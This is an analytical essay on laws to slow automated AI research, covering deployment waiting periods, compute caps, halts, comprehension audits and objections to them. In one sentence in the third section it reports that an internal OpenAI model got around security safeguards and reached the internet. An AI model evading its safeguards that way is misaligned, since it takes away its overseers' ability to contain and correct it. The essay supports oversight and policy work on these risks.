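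This design avoids most of the measurement problems of a research automation trigger. A regulator only has to compare two models, so it doesn't need nine months of data or a theory of what caused the speed-up. Developers also lose little by waiting if AI contributes little to their research. The AI Futures Project makes this point about its own, much stricter version, under which developers could do AI research only with models trained at least nine months earlier. Such a rule slows developers most when AI speeds up research most, so people who doubt that this will happen have less reason to oppose it. A law could therefore impose a short wait on every frontier model and use the trigger to lengthen it, say from 14 days to 90.

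The law still has to put a number on "significantly greater" and define when the clock starts. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer file a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, with an auditor. For a set number of days after that, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90, staff could use that version only for safety testing. They could keep training it, because banning that would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

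Anthropic's delayed training run was due to start in November and will now start in January at the earliest, or later if the company is dissatisfied with its progress on safety and security. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet. On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

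### How much time these measures would buy

Anthropic's training delay barely slows AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The company continues its other research during the delay, so it can start the postponed run with better methods.

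Waiting periods do better. The table combines Lifland's estimates with those in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

| Milestone | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | 2 weeks later | About 2 months later, for 60 to 90 days |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | 4 weeks later | 3.5 to 5 months later, for 60 to 90 days |
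| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days later | 126 days later, for 60 days |

The two sets of figures agree partly because both come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Lifland's estimates for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and that it covers every small improvement. The second assumption is generous, since Amodei's version covers only significant improvements.

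The gains are modest because researchers keep using the best model they already have. If a capability index rises by 28 points a year, a 60-day wait leaves them about 5 points behind the newest model, and a 14-day wait leaves them about 1 point behind. A nine-month lag would leave them 21 points behind.

The testing time may matter more than the delay itself, because staff and evaluators could look for dangerous behaviour before the model writes code for its successor. If they find a serious problem during the 14-day wait, the law should let the regulator extend it for that model until the developer fixes the problem.

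### Limits on pace and a halt

A limit on the pace of AI progress can apply to inputs or results. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof recommends a hard cap on a company's total research computing, a progressive tax below the cap, and a separate cap on individual training runs in case companies evade the other two. Inspectors could check all three with chip logs. A limit on results might bar a developer's capability index from rising by more than, say, 15 points a year. This is closer to the real concern, but it would have all the problems of the index.

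Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about which kind of limit to use. Amodei prefers to block capable models until safeguards catch up, which can slow companies down when the danger is greatest. The AI Futures Project agrees that this would be better if regulators did it well. A fixed cap slows progress mostly at lower capability levels, when extra time is worth less. But blocking models requires someone to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Companies will press that person to say yes, and a hostile government could use the judgement against a company it disliked. For now, Lifland prefers caps on research computing. Caps seem right for a trigger, since a court can review a number of chip-hours much more easily than a judgement about safeguards.

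A halt is the simplest of these measures to enforce. The government could order a developer to use all its computing for customers, which would leave none for training. Even this would not stop all progress, because the company could generate training data in advance and its staff could still think of more efficient methods. The AI Futures Project believes the US government could order such a halt today with almost no preparation. This is a good reason to prepare the milder duties early, since a government that hasn't may have to choose between a halt and doing nothing.

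### Comprehension audits

A halt could apply to only part of a company's work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes stopping only the work that the company's own staff don't understand. Independent auditors would choose a contribution, such as a change to the training method or a completed experiment, and study it. They would then question the people responsible, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. Those people couldn't use AI during the meeting.

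The staff would need to thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and the process that produced it. They would also need to know the findings and analysis well, but they wouldn't have to explain why the model behaves as it does beyond what the field already knows. They could divide this knowledge among themselves.

If the group failed, it would have to stop developing that contribution, and any release that depended on it, until it passed. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its permission to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases and add safeguards. Staff could appeal.

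The paper argues for this gate on the grounds that automation metrics don't show how much automation is too much, whereas a team that can't explain its own work has clearly lost oversight of it. It quotes an OpenAI researcher who says, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". It also cites randomized experiments in which AI help impaired developers' understanding of a new programming library without making them much faster on average.

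If 10% of a company's contributions were ones nobody understood, 40 random audits would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. A false alarm would do little harm, because it would stop only one project until the staff had studied it properly. So a law could require the audits on weak evidence that a company has crossed the threshold, or require them of every frontier developer. The duty for each project would end when its staff passed the audit.

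However, staff could have an AI system coach them the night before an audit, and understanding a system's parts doesn't guarantee understanding how they interact. A team could also fully understand a dangerous design. The audits are better at protecting human oversight than at slowing progress, although protecting oversight would also slow progress if AI produced research faster than people could learn it.

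### Objections

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14-day wait almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that Anthropic is six model generations away from AI that it can no longer stop, and that no progress happens during each wait. The waits would then delay that AI by 84 days in total. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do.

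On the same assumptions, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days. Gould and Bostock's 126 days is far short of the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), so Häggström is right about the scale. Lifland also wants longer waits, but he welcomes the 14 days partly as practice. For a legislature, the objection is mainly a reason to lengthen the wait or add other duties, since a rule that binds every frontier developer doesn't depend on one company's willingness to stop alone.

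Others suspect that the proposals serve Anthropic. The company had just filed for a stock market listing when it called for a coordinated pause in June, and Scientific American noted that sceptics could read such statements as a business strategy. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's November proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day he announced them (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026), but one morning's share price is poor evidence of motive. Amodei argues that six weeks is a substantial delay when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

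The worry about competition is more serious, and it depends on how the law is worded. If a wait applies only to models better than any other company's, the leader must wait while its rivals use their newest models immediately. This helps competition but may reward a less careful rival. If the law instead compares each model with the developer's own previous one, all developers near the frontier wait equally. A safety share is proportional to a developer's computing power, but a small developer may find it harder to spare than a large one with idle chips. This is another reason to start at 5%.

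Any American duty could also let Chinese developers catch up. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. The AI Futures Project puts the lead at 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American models and methods. Slower progress and better security would leave them less to copy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. By these rough estimates, the lead is long enough for waits of a few months and for a safety share, but not for a halt of several years, which would need an international agreement. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take several years.

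Some safety research needs the newest models, because older ones may not show the behaviour researchers want to study. Anthropic's wait therefore covers only research aimed at improving capabilities. But a team could again relabel its work to qualify for the exemption, since almost any experiment could be called a safety test. The AI Futures Project would drop such exemptions if companies abused them, or allow safety research only within the published share. A safety team could then use a new model on its first day, but it would have to publish what it did with the model.
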